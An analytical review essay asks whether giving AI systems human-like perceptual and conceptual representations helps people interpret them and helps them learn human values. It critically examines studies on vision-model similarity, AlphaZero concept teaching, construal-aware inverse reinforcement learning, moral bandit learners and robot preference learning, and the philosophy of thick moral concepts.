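These results are tentative because the study covered only six models. The ranges for coarse-grained and fine-grained matches overlap widely, so the study can't rule out a link with fine-grained similarity. It also compared pointing scores with about ten properties. A standard correction for ten comparisons would require a p-value below 0.005, and neither coarse-grained similarity nor locality meets that threshold for pointing. The paper describes its figures as rank correlations, but six models without ties can't produce a rank correlation of 0.91 (the nearest possible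 values are 0.89 and 0.94). The figures are probably ordinary correlations, which one unusual model can change a lot.

The AligNet measurements raise a further doubt. On coarse-grained Levels triplets, DINOv2 agreed with people most often, followed by SigLIP and then ViT-B. But among models with the same names and size, ViT-B had the highest pointing score, at 86, while SigLIP and DINOv2 both scored 71. The two teams may have used different versions of the models or taken vectors from different layers. Even so, the link between coarse-grained similarity and readable features seems to depend on how researchers measure similarity.

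Correlation also can't show whether a closer match makes features readable. Models with a good coarse-grained match may happen to have local features, as Colin and co-authors acknowledge. A better test is to change the match within one model. *Does human-alignment benefit interpretability?*, a 2026 workshop paper, compares DINOv2 with a version retrained to fit human similarity judgments, and with DINOv3. People found the retrained model's features significantly easier to locate than those of either of the other two models.

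This is the most direct evidence that a perceptual match helps inspection, though it comes from a single retrained model. The comparison doesn't include a DINOv2 that had similar extra training without human judgments. That control matters because, in the AligNet experiments, much of the improvement on some tasks came from copying a stronger teacher model rather than from the human data.

Other ways of measuring readability can also rank models differently. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) replaced most of the human work with language models. One program captioned small squares of each picture. A language model used the captions to infer what a feature stood for and predict how strongly it would fire on other squares. The feature's score was the correlation between those predictions and its actual activity.

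SigLIP's features scored highest on average with one type of autoencoder, and a supervised ViT's scored lowest. With another type, DINOv2's scored highest and SigLIP's lowest. The automated score agreed moderately well with human judgments in a small survey (a correlation of 0.62 across 14 pictures), but it didn't track the other common measures of interpretability. The ranking that Colin and co-authors found may therefore depend partly on their choice of autoencoder and task.

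Even a perfect score on these tasks would show only part of what an overseer needs to know. Colin and co-authors studied the final layer of each model and chose features for their role in image classification. An overseer also needs to know how a model arrives at its features and what it does with them. For example, someone who correctly identifies a feature for snow still has to discover that the model uses it to recognise wolves. Colin and co-authors also warn that a model with readable features may still fail on unfamiliar kinds of data.

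### Teaching people the machine's concepts

Researchers could teach people a model's concepts instead of making those concepts more human. In *Alignment and Interpretability* (2023), the interpretability researcher Been Kim argues that this may be the only way to communicate well with machines. Kim pictures human and machine concepts as two overlapping circles and compares the difference between them to the Korean word *jeong*, which means a bond somewhere between liking and loving that grows slowly and is never romantic. An outsider has to learn a good deal about Korean culture to understand it fully.

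Kim mainly objects that interpretability researchers have acted as if humans and models had the same concepts. One example is their use of saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to a model's decision. In 2018, Kim and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, which made its predictions meaningless, yet the maps looked almost the same. People had been seeing explanations in maps that revealed little about the model. Kim also expects unforeseen harm to come from the model's concepts that people don't share, so leaving those concepts unexplored would be risky.

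Chess is a convenient place to try the alternative because researchers can check whether a new idea works. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that the program still acquired many human chess concepts, which researchers could predict accurately from its internal activity. However, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found that human concepts faded in the deeper layers of another strong chess model.

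Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it explores a tree of possible continuations. The researchers compared its preferred line of play with a worse one and looked for a direction *v* in its internal activity that was stronger along the preferred line. They solved

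minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*,

where *z*ₜ⁺ and *z*ₜ⁻ are AlphaZero's activity along the better and worse lines, and ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the entries in *v*. Keeping that sum small leaves most entries at zero and so gives a simpler concept. For concepts that explain what a plan avoids, the inequality is reversed.

Most of the directions they found were of no use for teaching. To filter them, the team trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a single concept, and kept the concept only if this training helped the weaker version on new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The team then tested whether each remaining concept was easier to build from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games, and dropped the 27.1% that were not.

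Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, studied the remaining concepts. Each received three or four different concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved puzzles unaided, then saw AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The concepts came without names or descriptions. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

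| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural developing square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king's defences, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The weakness later allowed White to sacrifice the queen for a long-term advantage. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

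Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, but the published counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. Chance still would not readily explain the gain, but it is less certain than the paper suggests.

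It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. They may have picked up a general habit of looking for strange moves, as the researchers note. The researchers checked for this with the student network by training some students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they ran no such comparison with the grandmasters. It is therefore unknown how much the grandmasters would have gained from seeing AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles.

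People and AlphaZero use the same pieces, squares and legal moves. The grandmasters still missed its plans because it gave weight to different features of a position and combined them differently. The shared board and rules let them study those plans, since every example was a position they could read, but didn't supply the concepts behind them.

Teaching also takes a lot of effort. This study needed some of the best players in the world to make progress on 13 concepts in a game with clear rules. In most fields, overseers would have no equally reliable way to check whether a machine's unfamiliar idea was good, or whether they had understood it.

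After Kim's talk, an audience member asked why researchers shouldn't restrict the machine's concepts instead of expanding people's. Training a model to match human perception is a mild form of that restriction. Kim's reply dealt with how much people could learn. Kim conceded that M, the machine's set of concepts, is too big to learn in full and that some of it may be beyond present human intelligence. Kim therefore proposes choosing which concepts to learn, starting with those behind particular problems, such as a model's tendency to make things up.

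## Does a human-like representation help an AI learn what people value?

An AI whose concepts people can read may still pursue the wrong goals, so engineers also need a way to teach it what people value. One approach is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system receives a numerical reward for its actions and learns to collect as much as it can. The inverse version starts from a person's actions and infers the reward the person was after. If *R* is a possible reward and ζ is the path the person took, Bayes' rule gives

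P(*R* | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | *R*) × P(*R*).

Standard methods calculate P(ζ | *R*), the probability of behavior ζ given reward function *R*, by assuming that the person knows how the task works and acts almost optimally. Rane and colleagues reject this assumption in their 2023 paper on concept alignment. People plan with a construal, a simplified picture of the situation that leaves out some details. If someone stands in a bicycle lane without noticing the lane, an observer who assumes they know it's there might conclude that they want to be hit. Rane and colleagues call concept alignment a prerequisite for value alignment because of mistakes like this.

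### Alice and the unlocked buildings

In the main example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that she can reach only by walking through unlocked buildings. Alice thinks all the buildings are locked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows which buildings are unlocked infers that she prefers fast food.

Rane and colleagues simulated this in a gridworld, a map of squares on which a walker moves one square at a time. Dark blue blocks are obstacles, but some contain light blue squares, called notches, that a walker can pass through. Some walkers use the notches, while others treat every block as solid. Each walker crosses three maps, and on two of them it can reach the pink goal only by using the notches.

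A made-up example shows how the wrong inference arises. Suppose an observer watches Alice make three trips. On two, the bakery is in the courtyard and she goes to the restaurant. On the third, the bakery is on an open street and she goes there. Alice picks her favourite 95% of the time when she thinks both places are available to her, and always goes to the restaurant when she thinks it is the only one available.

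| What might be true of Alice | Probability of the three trips |
|---|---|
| Prefers the bakery, knows about the doors | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.002 |
| Prefers the bakery, doesn't know | 1 × 1 × 0.95 = 0.950 |
| Prefers the restaurant, knows about the doors | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.045 |
| Prefers the restaurant, doesn't know | 1 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.050 |

A standard observer considers only the two rows in which Alice knows about the doors, and gives a probability of 5% that she prefers the bakery. An observer who starts with equal odds on all four rows gives 91%. The second observer uses the remedy that Rane and colleagues propose, which is to infer the reward and the construal together:

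P(*R*, *T̃* | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | *R*, *T̃*) × P(*R*, *T̃*),

where *T̃* is the person's own idea of what each action leads to. The third trip is essential. After the two courtyard trips alone, the second observer would give the bakery only 35%, because a person who can't see a way in behaves the same whatever she prefers.

The simulations had the same outcome. When the walker preferred the pink goal but ignored the notches, the standard method inferred with high confidence that the walker preferred the yellow one. The joint method inferred the preference correctly, although the walker had reached the pink goal on only one of the three maps. When walkers understood the notches, the two methods did about equally well.

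### How much harm the wrong assumption can do

Rane and colleagues also give a formal limit on the damage, taken from earlier work by Viano and colleagues. It compares two learners, one that allows for the person's construal and one that doesn't, by how much reward their resulting behaviour earns in the real task. The gap is at most

γ |*R*|max / (1 − γ)² × max ‖*T* − *T̃*‖₁.

Here γ sets how much future rewards count compared with immediate ones, |*R*|max is the largest possible reward for one step, and the last term measures how far the person's beliefs about an action's results can be from the truth. The limit rises quickly as γ increases, and in proportion to the largest reward and the person's error.

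This result gives less support to the argument than it seems to. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the largest reward is 1. Alice thinks that walking into an unlocked building would leave her where she is, when it would take her through, so the last term has its maximum value of 2. The formula then gives a limit of 180. But with these numbers total reward always lies between −10 and 10, so the gap can't exceed 20 anyway. The formula lowers that limit only when the last term is below about 0.22, which means mild errors about probabilities, much smaller than Alice's. The evidence that any harm occurs comes from the simulations, since an upper limit can't show it.

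### Do people allow for each other's concepts?

Rane and colleagues showed 100 people the same paths and asked whether each walker realised that the notches were passable and whether the walker preferred the pink goal. In the three easier scenarios, 98% or 99% judged the preference correctly. In the hard scenario, where the standard method failed, 70% did. Across all four scenarios, people's answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and 0.76 with the standard method's. Four points are too few to distinguish those correlations. The hard scenario is better evidence, because the two methods gave opposite answers there and most people agreed with the joint one.

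Participants knew from the instructions that notches can be hard to see and that some walkers might not be paying attention to them. The experiment therefore shows that people can reason about someone else's construal when they know it may differ from their own. It doesn't show how often they would consider that possibility without being told.

### Sharing a picture and knowing someone else's

All the walkers in this experiment can see the same map, including the light blue squares, but they differ in what they notice and what they know about it. Giving an AI human-like vision would not prevent the mistake, since two people with identical eyesight could make it about each other.

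The AI doesn't need to adopt the person's concepts either. An AI that also believed every building was locked would judge Alice's preference correctly, with 95% confidence on the numbers above, but it couldn't tell her about the way through. A useful assistant needs both its own more accurate beliefs and a model of hers. This kind of "concept alignment" is closer to understanding another person's point of view than to having the same representation. It also has a drawback, because a human simulator uses a good model of what people believe to tell its overseers what they already think.

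In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to driving. In their simplest task, a car earns 100 points for reaching a goal, loses 100 for hitting a parked car, and slides sideways 40% of the time when it drives on ice. They simulated a driver who tends to overlook ice, then tried to explain the driver's behaviour with standard inverse reinforcement learning. They let the method add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust how random and how patient it assumed the driver to be. Even the best fit was noisier than the simulated driver and sometimes missed the goal. It also kept to one of two ice patches that the driver had used about equally. An observer can't always make up for a wrong assumption about attention by inferring a strange preference.

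The team's own method estimates what a driver tends to overlook. It worked for simulated drivers in ten real traffic scenes, using about 12 minutes of driving for each. In the simple task, biases about parked cars were the hardest to estimate, because the penalty for a crash is so large that almost every driver attends to parked cars. Banerjee and colleagues assumed they already knew the reward, and they tested no human drivers. Inferring values and concepts together, as the Alice example requires, is still unproven in anything as complicated as traffic.

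### Learning moral judgments from similar cases

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested a different benefit in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. Suppose a household robot steals some candy and its owner objects. The robot should then avoid other actions the owner would consider similar, without trying each one. Its success depends on which actions it represents as similar.

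Their theory describes a learner that predicts the value of a new action from the values of known ones, giving more weight to those it finds more alike. In the simplest case there are two known actions with values *y*₁ and *y*₂. Their similarity to each other is *p*, and the new action's similarity to each of them is *g*. The prediction is

*ŷ* = *g*(*y*₁ + *y*₂) / (1 + *p*).

Suppose the known actions are two thefts that a person scores −2 and −3. By the person's own judgment, the thefts have similarity *p* = 0.2 to each other, and a new action has similarity *g* = 0.6 to each of them. The prediction for the new action is then −2.5. If the learner estimates *g* as 0.1 instead, it predicts −0.4, which makes the new action look nearly harmless. If it has the correct *g* but estimates *p* as 0.7, it predicts −1.8. An error in the similarity between new and known actions therefore distorts the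 prediction more than an equal error in the similarity between known actions. Wynn and colleagues derive the same pattern for larger numbers of actions, assuming that all similarities of the same kind are equal.

The theory measures error against the predictions of a learner that uses the person's own similarity judgments. It assumes that people's sense of similarity is a good guide to their values, an assumption that has to be tested by experiment.

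The first experiment by Wynn and colleagues couldn't test whether a human-like representation helps an AI learn what people value, because they computed the "human" similarities between actions from the actions' moral scores. The experiment used a multi-armed bandit, a task in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees the reward only for that one. The options were 50 imaginary actions with moral scores from −3 to 3. To degrade a learner's representation, the researchers replaced the scores of up to 50 actions with random ones and recomputed the similarities, but left the real rewards unchanged. Over more than 2,300 runs with three kinds of learner, a closer match with the original similarities was associated with higher average reward (rank correlation 0.65 to 0.75) and fewer immoral actions (−0.70 to −0.80). But two actions counted as similar only if they had similar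 moral scores, so a learner that lost the similarities also lost information about the values themselves. The runs did show that a bad enough representation is worse than none, since learners below a certain level of match did worse than a standard method that learns about each action separately.

### What happened with human judgments

The second experiment used real judgments of 50 written actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or paying for a cup of coffee at a café. Two hundred people rated how similar pairs of actions were, and another 200 rated the actions from 0 to 100 on morality and nine other qualities. Wynn and colleagues then took similarities from 20 language models. Sixteen were models that turn text into vectors, and the other four were GPT models prompted to rate each pair. The models' rank correlations with the human similarity ratings ranged from 0.06 to 0.40,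 and GPT-4 had the highest.

Each learner used one model's similarities. It had 1,000 turns to learn from 25 of the actions, choosing among ten at a time, and then chose among the other 25 without further feedback. Actions that people had scored below 50 counted as bad. The table shows how human-like similarity correlated with reward and with the number of bad actions for six of the ten qualities.

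| Quality to learn | Reward while learning | Bad actions while learning | Reward on new actions | Bad actions on new actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 | −0.56 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 | −0.51 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

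The results for new actions support the theory for every quality except difficulty, which probably varies more from person to person. The theory's more specific prediction also held. For morality, reward on new actions correlated more strongly with the match between old and new actions (0.77) than with the match among the old ones (0.50).

The evidence for safety during learning is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, learners with more human-like similarities took slightly more bad actions while they learned. Wynn and colleagues explain that these learners took more actions scoring just below 50, the cut-off for a bad action, and far fewer very bad ones. That would still be an improvement, but the count of bad actions doesn't measure it.

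The paper reports very small p-values for most of these correlations, so it must treat repeated runs of the same model as separate observations. With one observation for each of the 20 models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Several of the correlations for new actions meet that threshold, but none of those in the learning columns above do.

Two further experiments help to show that the similarities themselves made the difference. When Wynn and colleagues gradually moved each model's similarities towards the human ones, its performance improved. They also tried similarities based only on the number of characters in each description. When the goal was morality, learners using human similarities took 38 bad actions on average in the learning phase, while those using length took 594. When the goal was to choose long descriptions, length worked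 better. A human-like representation therefore helps an AI learn things that people's sense of similarity reflects, but it doesn't help with every task.

The study did not test perception. Its items were sentences, its models were language models, and people compared what the sentences meant. One item describes rescuing a distressed girl, as a lifeguard, only because she was flirting with you. In a picture, this would look like any other rescue. The study therefore supports matching people's semantic and moral sense of similarity, but provides no evidence about whether an AI should see as people do.

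### Robots that learn which visual details matter

Robotics comes closer to a visual test, because a robot with a camera has to judge from images whether it is doing what its user wants. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023) argue that engineers should make matching the robot's representation to the person's a goal in its own right, because people judge the robot's performance. For a robot carrying a mug, the representation might include the mug's angle as well as the efficiency of the movement.

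Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, built a method for doing this from video, called RAPL. It starts with a vision model trained on ImageNet and adjusts only the last layer, using sets of three videos of a robot at work. If a person likes video A best, then B, then C, the training moves A closer to B than to C. It does this by raising the probability

e^(−*d*(A,B)) / (e^(−*d*(A,B)) + e^(−*d*(A,C))),

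where *d* is the distance between two videos in the model's representation. To compute that distance, the method pairs up the frames of the two videos in whichever way makes the total difference smallest. The robot then earns more reward the better its own video matches a good demonstration.

In one simulated task, a robot arm had to push two objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. With 150 rankings, a robot trained with RAPL succeeded about 70% of the time, roughly as often as one that received the true reward. Robots that used other visual representations, or a reward predicted directly from the same 150 rankings, succeeded at most about 10% of the time. With 25 rankings, RAPL reached 45%. A program generated all the rankings from a known reward, so these simulations included no human judgments.

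Tian and colleagues also compared RAPL with other vision models by measuring how well each learned reward tracked the true one over time. The rank correlation was 0.59 for RAPL and −0.09 for the same ImageNet model without the adjustment. Two models trained on Ego4D, a collection of thousands of hours of video from cameras that people wear, scored −0.10 and 0.03, so training on video from a human viewpoint did not produce a reward that matched what the user cared about. All these models compared the robot with the same kind of demonstration, so RAPL's better result must come from the rankings.

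Tian and colleagues use *visual representation alignment* in an unusual sense. Unlike in the odd-one-out tests, two videos count as similar if the person values them similarly, so the model learns values and representation at once. This training can even make the model's vision less human. In a harder version of the task, the person cared about the shapes of objects and not their colours, so the best representation ignored colour, which most people can't help seeing. The study did not test a model trained on neutral similarity judgments, so its results don't show whether such a model would learn values more easily.

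A later version, *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024), used a real robot arm and real human rankings. The user wanted the robot to lift a cup by its handle, place a fork gently in a bowl, and pick up a bag of chips without crushing them. RAPL learned from 20 rankings for each task and then generated 200 artificial rankings to retrain the robot. The table shows the share of 15 trials in which the user approved of the robot's behaviour.

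| How the robot learned the user's preference | Cup | Fork | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any feedback | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| RAPL, 20 human rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Reward predicted directly, 20 human rankings | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Reward predicted directly, 60 human rankings | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 100 human rankings, no learned reward | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Ego4D model trained to fill in hidden parts of images | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
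| Ego4D model trained on video with descriptions | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

With 20 human rankings, RAPL did about as well as training on 100. This matters because collecting 200 rankings for one task takes about a day. Each condition had only 15 trials, so a difference of 0.1 in success rate is one or two trials. RAPL outperformed direct prediction from the same 20 rankings by much more than that, but it also had demonstrations to compare the robot's behavior with.

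### From looking to naming

Later methods give the robot more explicit information about what matters. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) also learns from first-person video, but it predicts how people move the objects relevant to a task and rewards the robot for moving them the same way. This gives the video a purpose that general training on Ego4D lacked. In contrast, *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) first learns a representation from many users' unlabelled recordings, then fits it to their preferences. It acknowledges that this order is difficult because nothing in unlabelled data specifies which features to keep.

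A robot can also ask people for the information it needs. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot explains which feature its learned reward leaves uncertain, such as its distance from a person or a laptop, and requests demonstrations that would resolve the uncertainty. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), people correct the robot in words. If someone tells a robot carrying coffee not to spill it on the laptop, a language model can add distance from the laptop to the robot's list of features, broaden that feature to cover all electronic devices, and delete features that don't matter, such as distance from a wooden bowl.

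In a simple navigation task that needed all three kinds of edit, this editing method, called FLEX, scored 0.99 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible behaviour) to 1 (the best). A method that could only add features scored 0.69, one that could only remove them from a long list scored 0.83, and a language model that rewrote the whole list at once scored 0.78. Twelve people then corrected a simulated robot arm in their own words, and they rated FLEX significantly higher than the add-only and remove-only methods for understanding what they meant. However, they were told which preference to convey, and according to the paper, the method can fail when a preference is personal or unusual.

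The features in these tests are only partly visual. The robot had to keep coffee away from electronics, a candle away from flammable things and a bowling ball away from fragile ones. A box of tissues and a roll of paper towels belong together because they burn. People know this from experience and can't tell it from a picture. A person can name such a category in a few words, but a robot given only a demonstration has to guess it.

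Poor perception can still ruin a reward that is otherwise correct. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) describes a robot that was told to put an onion in a pot but put in an egg. Four existing vision-language models scored this attempt 4 or 5 out of 5, when the right score was 1. The instruction was clear and contained no difficult value concept, but the models failed to connect it to what was in the video.

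### Is "prerequisite" too strong?

FLEX and many similar methods write the reward for a path as

*R* = θ · Φ,

where Φ lists the features of the path and θ says how much the person cares about each. This makes it possible to say exactly when concepts must come first. Suppose a robot with a cup of coffee can take a path of length 1.0 that passes 0.1 from a laptop, or one of length 1.4 that stays 0.6 away, and its user chooses the longer one. A robot whose only feature is length can explain this only by concluding that the user likes long paths. If it also has distance from the laptop, it can give length a weight of −1 and distance a weight of 2. The paths then score −0.8 and −0.2, and the longer one wins for the right reason. No amount of feedback about θ can make up for a feature that Φ lacks and can't express in some other way. In that sense Rane and colleagues are right.

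In *Concept Alignment*, Rane and colleagues write that people and AI systems must align their concepts before they can try to align values. Yet their own gridworld method infers both at the same time, RAPL learns its features from preferences, and FLEX corrects features after a person has seen the robot do something unwelcome. People often discover that a concept is missing through a disagreement about values. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the field, similarly describes value alignment as a repeated, two-way process.

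Wynn and colleagues call a close match with people's sense of similarity helpful but not sufficient, and one of their results suggests that it may not be necessary either. They had nine chat models, including GPT-4, play the moral bandit game directly. Most averaged less than one immoral action while learning, although GPT-4's similarity ratings had a correlation of only 0.40 with people's. Across the nine models, the correlation between how human-like their similarity ratings were and how much reward they earned was just 0.1. The models had already been trained extensively on human preferences, which seems to have taught them the relevant judgments in a different way.

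*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) defends the strong claim against such cases by arguing that training on human feedback works where people and the AI already tacitly share representations. That could be true of chat models, which learn from human text. But unless researchers measure the shared representations separately, any successful training can be taken as proof that they existed.

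A human-like representation most clearly helps a learner extend a few judgments to new cases, much as AligNet training helped vision models learn categories from single examples. RAPL did better with 20 rankings than direct prediction did with 60, and Wynn and colleagues' learners chose better among actions they had never tried. In both experiments, though, the helpful similarities already reflected meaning or preference. A direct test of perception would give the same few rankings to two robots that differed only in how well their vision matched neutral human similarity judgments. Until someone runs this test, it is justified to call having the concepts a preference depends on a "prerequisite" for learning that preference, but too strong to say the same of seeing the world as people do.

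## Are value concepts built from perceptual ones?

Human-like perception would matter more if concepts such as harm and fairness were built from sights, sounds and feelings. An AI that perceived as people do would then already have the components of these concepts, and learning values would mostly mean combining them. The argument that a perceptual match matters little assumes instead that these concepts are abstract and social and depend little on how things look. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about this.

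### Abstract thought from the senses

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou's theory of perceptual symbol systems holds that people think by partly re-running perception. In this theory, someone who thinks about dogs reactivates some of the brain patterns left by seeing, hearing and stroking them, and perhaps by the movement of throwing a ball. Barsalou calls the accumulated patterns for a category a simulator. Social categories can have simulators too, and the one for "politician" would combine how politicians look and sound with the emotions they provoke and people's habits for dealing with them.

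Truth is harder to explain this way because it doesn't look like anything. Barsalou proposes that a person hears a claim, imagines the situation it describes, compares it with what is there, and experiences the match. The theory therefore counts inner experiences, such as anger or a sense that two things fit, as perceptual material alongside sight and hearing. This makes it more plausible as an account of harm or fairness, but less helpful to anyone hoping a model can learn those concepts from images. A vision model could agree with people about every photograph and still lack many of the inner experiences that, on this theory, make up those concepts.

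Peter Gärdenfors, a cognitive scientist, describes concepts as regions in a space whose first dimensions come from the senses. The dimensions of colour are hue, saturation and brightness, and *blue* is one region of the space they form. Hue runs in a circle, although wavelengths of light run along a line, so the space reflects the human visual system as well as the light. Gärdenfors expects the regions of natural concepts to be convex, which means that if two shades are blue, so is every shade between them. That would help explain how people learn a concept from a few examples.

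On this account, much of the effort in learning new concepts goes into acquiring new dimensions. A child who thinks a glass holds more juice because it is taller has not yet separated volume from height. Once the child can separate them, comparing glasses by volume is fairly easy.

Values seem to need extra dimensions of this kind. Suppose a system represents injuries only by the depth of the cut, and learns that a 2-millimetre scratch and a 40-millimetre stab were both wrong. A surgeon's 20-millimetre incision falls between them, so the system classes it as wrong too. Adding a dimension for whether the person consented would separate surgery from assault. Gärdenfors's theory allows for such a dimension, though it doesn't come from vision.

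The linguist George Lakoff proposes another way that abstract thought could draw on bodily experience, through metaphor. People speak of owing an apology, paying someone back, being upright or having dirty hands. Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argue that people also reason about morality this way, using the structure of physical and everyday experience. With Rafael Núñez, Lakoff extended the approach to mathematics. But a metaphor rarely settles a moral question. Revenge, compensation and forgiveness are all ways to clear a wrong if it is like a debt, and people with the same bodily sense of balance disagree about which is right.

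Perception might also be a basis for concern for others without supplying value concepts. Newborn babies turn towards face-like patterns, and many cry when they hear another baby cry. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair proposed that sad faces and cries interrupt aggression, and that children come to find an act disturbing because they have associated it with a victim's distress. Blair found that offenders with psychopathy, who tend to respond weakly to others' distress, distinguished less than other offenders between moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, and breaches of convention, such as talking in class. But in 2012 Aharoni and colleagues tested a larger group of inmates and found that overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well inmates told the two apart. This suggests that some people may have value concepts but lack concern for others.

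### From Flatland to the camera

Sotala brought Barsalou's and Gärdenfors's ideas into AI safety in 2015 posts on concept learning. If people build complicated concepts by combining simpler dimensions, an AI that starts with similar dimensions and combines them in similar ways could arrive at similar concepts. Sotala also warned that the AI might later acquire dimensions that people lack.

In the example, a rectangle marks a forbidden area in a two-dimensional world, and an inhabitant then discovers height. The rule doesn't specify whether the walls extend upwards for ever, or whether someone may enter from above. Landowners faced a version of this problem when aeroplanes arrived. Courts and legislators eventually decided that ownership of the air stops at some height, but they could not have worked out that height from the old boundaries on the ground.

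Sotala worried about machines whose concepts have more dimensions than people's, but the concepts of today's image models have fewer. People judge theft partly by ownership, permission and intention. A system that has learned only visual dimensions lacks these, even if its visual dimensions match people's perfectly.

### Two identical scenes

Two events can look identical on camera even though only one is a theft. For example, a woman might take an umbrella from the stand in a café and walk out. This is theft if she knows the umbrella belongs to a stranger, but not if it is hers.

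If a recording of someone taking their own umbrella looks identical to one of someone stealing an umbrella, any rule that uses only the recording must give both the same verdict, however well it matches human vision. The rule could still look accurate. If nine out of ten people in such recordings are taking their own umbrella, a rule that always answers "no theft" is right 90% of the time but misses every theft.

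Other facts that the camera misses can also change the verdict:

| Whose umbrella it is | What else is true | Theft? |
|---|---|---|
| Hers | Nothing unusual | No |
| A stranger's | She knows | Yes |
| A stranger's | She mistakes it for her own | No |
| A friend's | The friend said she could borrow it | No |
| The café's | Customers may take one when it rains | No |

A longer recording might help, because it could show her arriving with the umbrella or buying it a year earlier. The example therefore doesn't show that theft is independent of everything people can perceive. But the earlier footage would be ambiguous in the same way, since handing over money for an umbrella could be a purchase, a deposit on a hired one or a scene in a play. It is a purchase because of an agreement and the rules about what such agreements do.

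The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used the term "thick description" for an account of what someone is doing that includes intentions and purposes as well as bodily movements. Moral verdicts usually need descriptions of this kind, and more detail can reverse them. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith, 2000) gives an example in which the verdict on a broken promise changes twice, although the act itself looks the same throughout. Breaking the promise seems wrong at first, then right when it turns out to have been necessary to save a life, then wrong again when it turns out that many more lives were lost as a result.

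Perception can still play a large part in how people learn these concepts. A child may learn what stealing is by watching other children snatch toys, and may picture a snatched toy whenever the word comes up. In that case perception helps cause the child to have the concept. It would be part of the concept's content only if how stealing looks helped determine what counts as stealing, and the umbrella example suggests that it doesn't. *Red* is different, because it is hard to say what makes something red without mentioning how it looks to people.

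Barsalou treats the re-run experience as the concept itself, whereas Blair's theory is about what causes the concept to form. Sensory activity in the brain while people think about fairness would be compatible with either theory, because an image can accompany a thought without being part of its meaning. A better test is whether a person or model that learned a concept with little of the usual perception has the same concept. This is why researchers study blind people and models trained only on text.

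### Thick concepts and the outsider

People use many moral words to describe and judge at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* contrasts thin concepts, such as *good* and *wrong*, with thick ones, such as *cruel*, *selfish* and *courageous*. Calling an act wrong conveys little about what happened, whereas calling it selfish usually condemns it and also implies that someone put their own interests ahead of other people's. Fairness is arguably a thick concept. Consent is a borderline case, because saying that someone consented doesn't in itself praise or condemn anything.

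In 1981 the philosopher John McDowell argued that nobody can separate such a concept into a neutral description and an attitude towards whatever fits the description. The argument has two premises:

- If the separation were possible, an outsider who didn't grasp the attitude could learn the description and apply the word correctly to new cases.
- No such outsider could do this.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* illustrates the argument with the word "chaste". Someone who doesn't understand the sexual morality behind the word may memorise everything a community has called chaste and still not know whether a new style of dress counts. The outsider doesn't have to accept that morality. Bernard Williams, who introduced the term "thick concept", thought an anthropologist could learn to apply such a concept by grasping its point in imagination. Koons (2001) gives a stricter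 version, on which anyone without our typical concerns and emotional nature would lose track of where our moral concepts apply. On this version, most imaginable AI systems would be unable to apply those concepts reliably.

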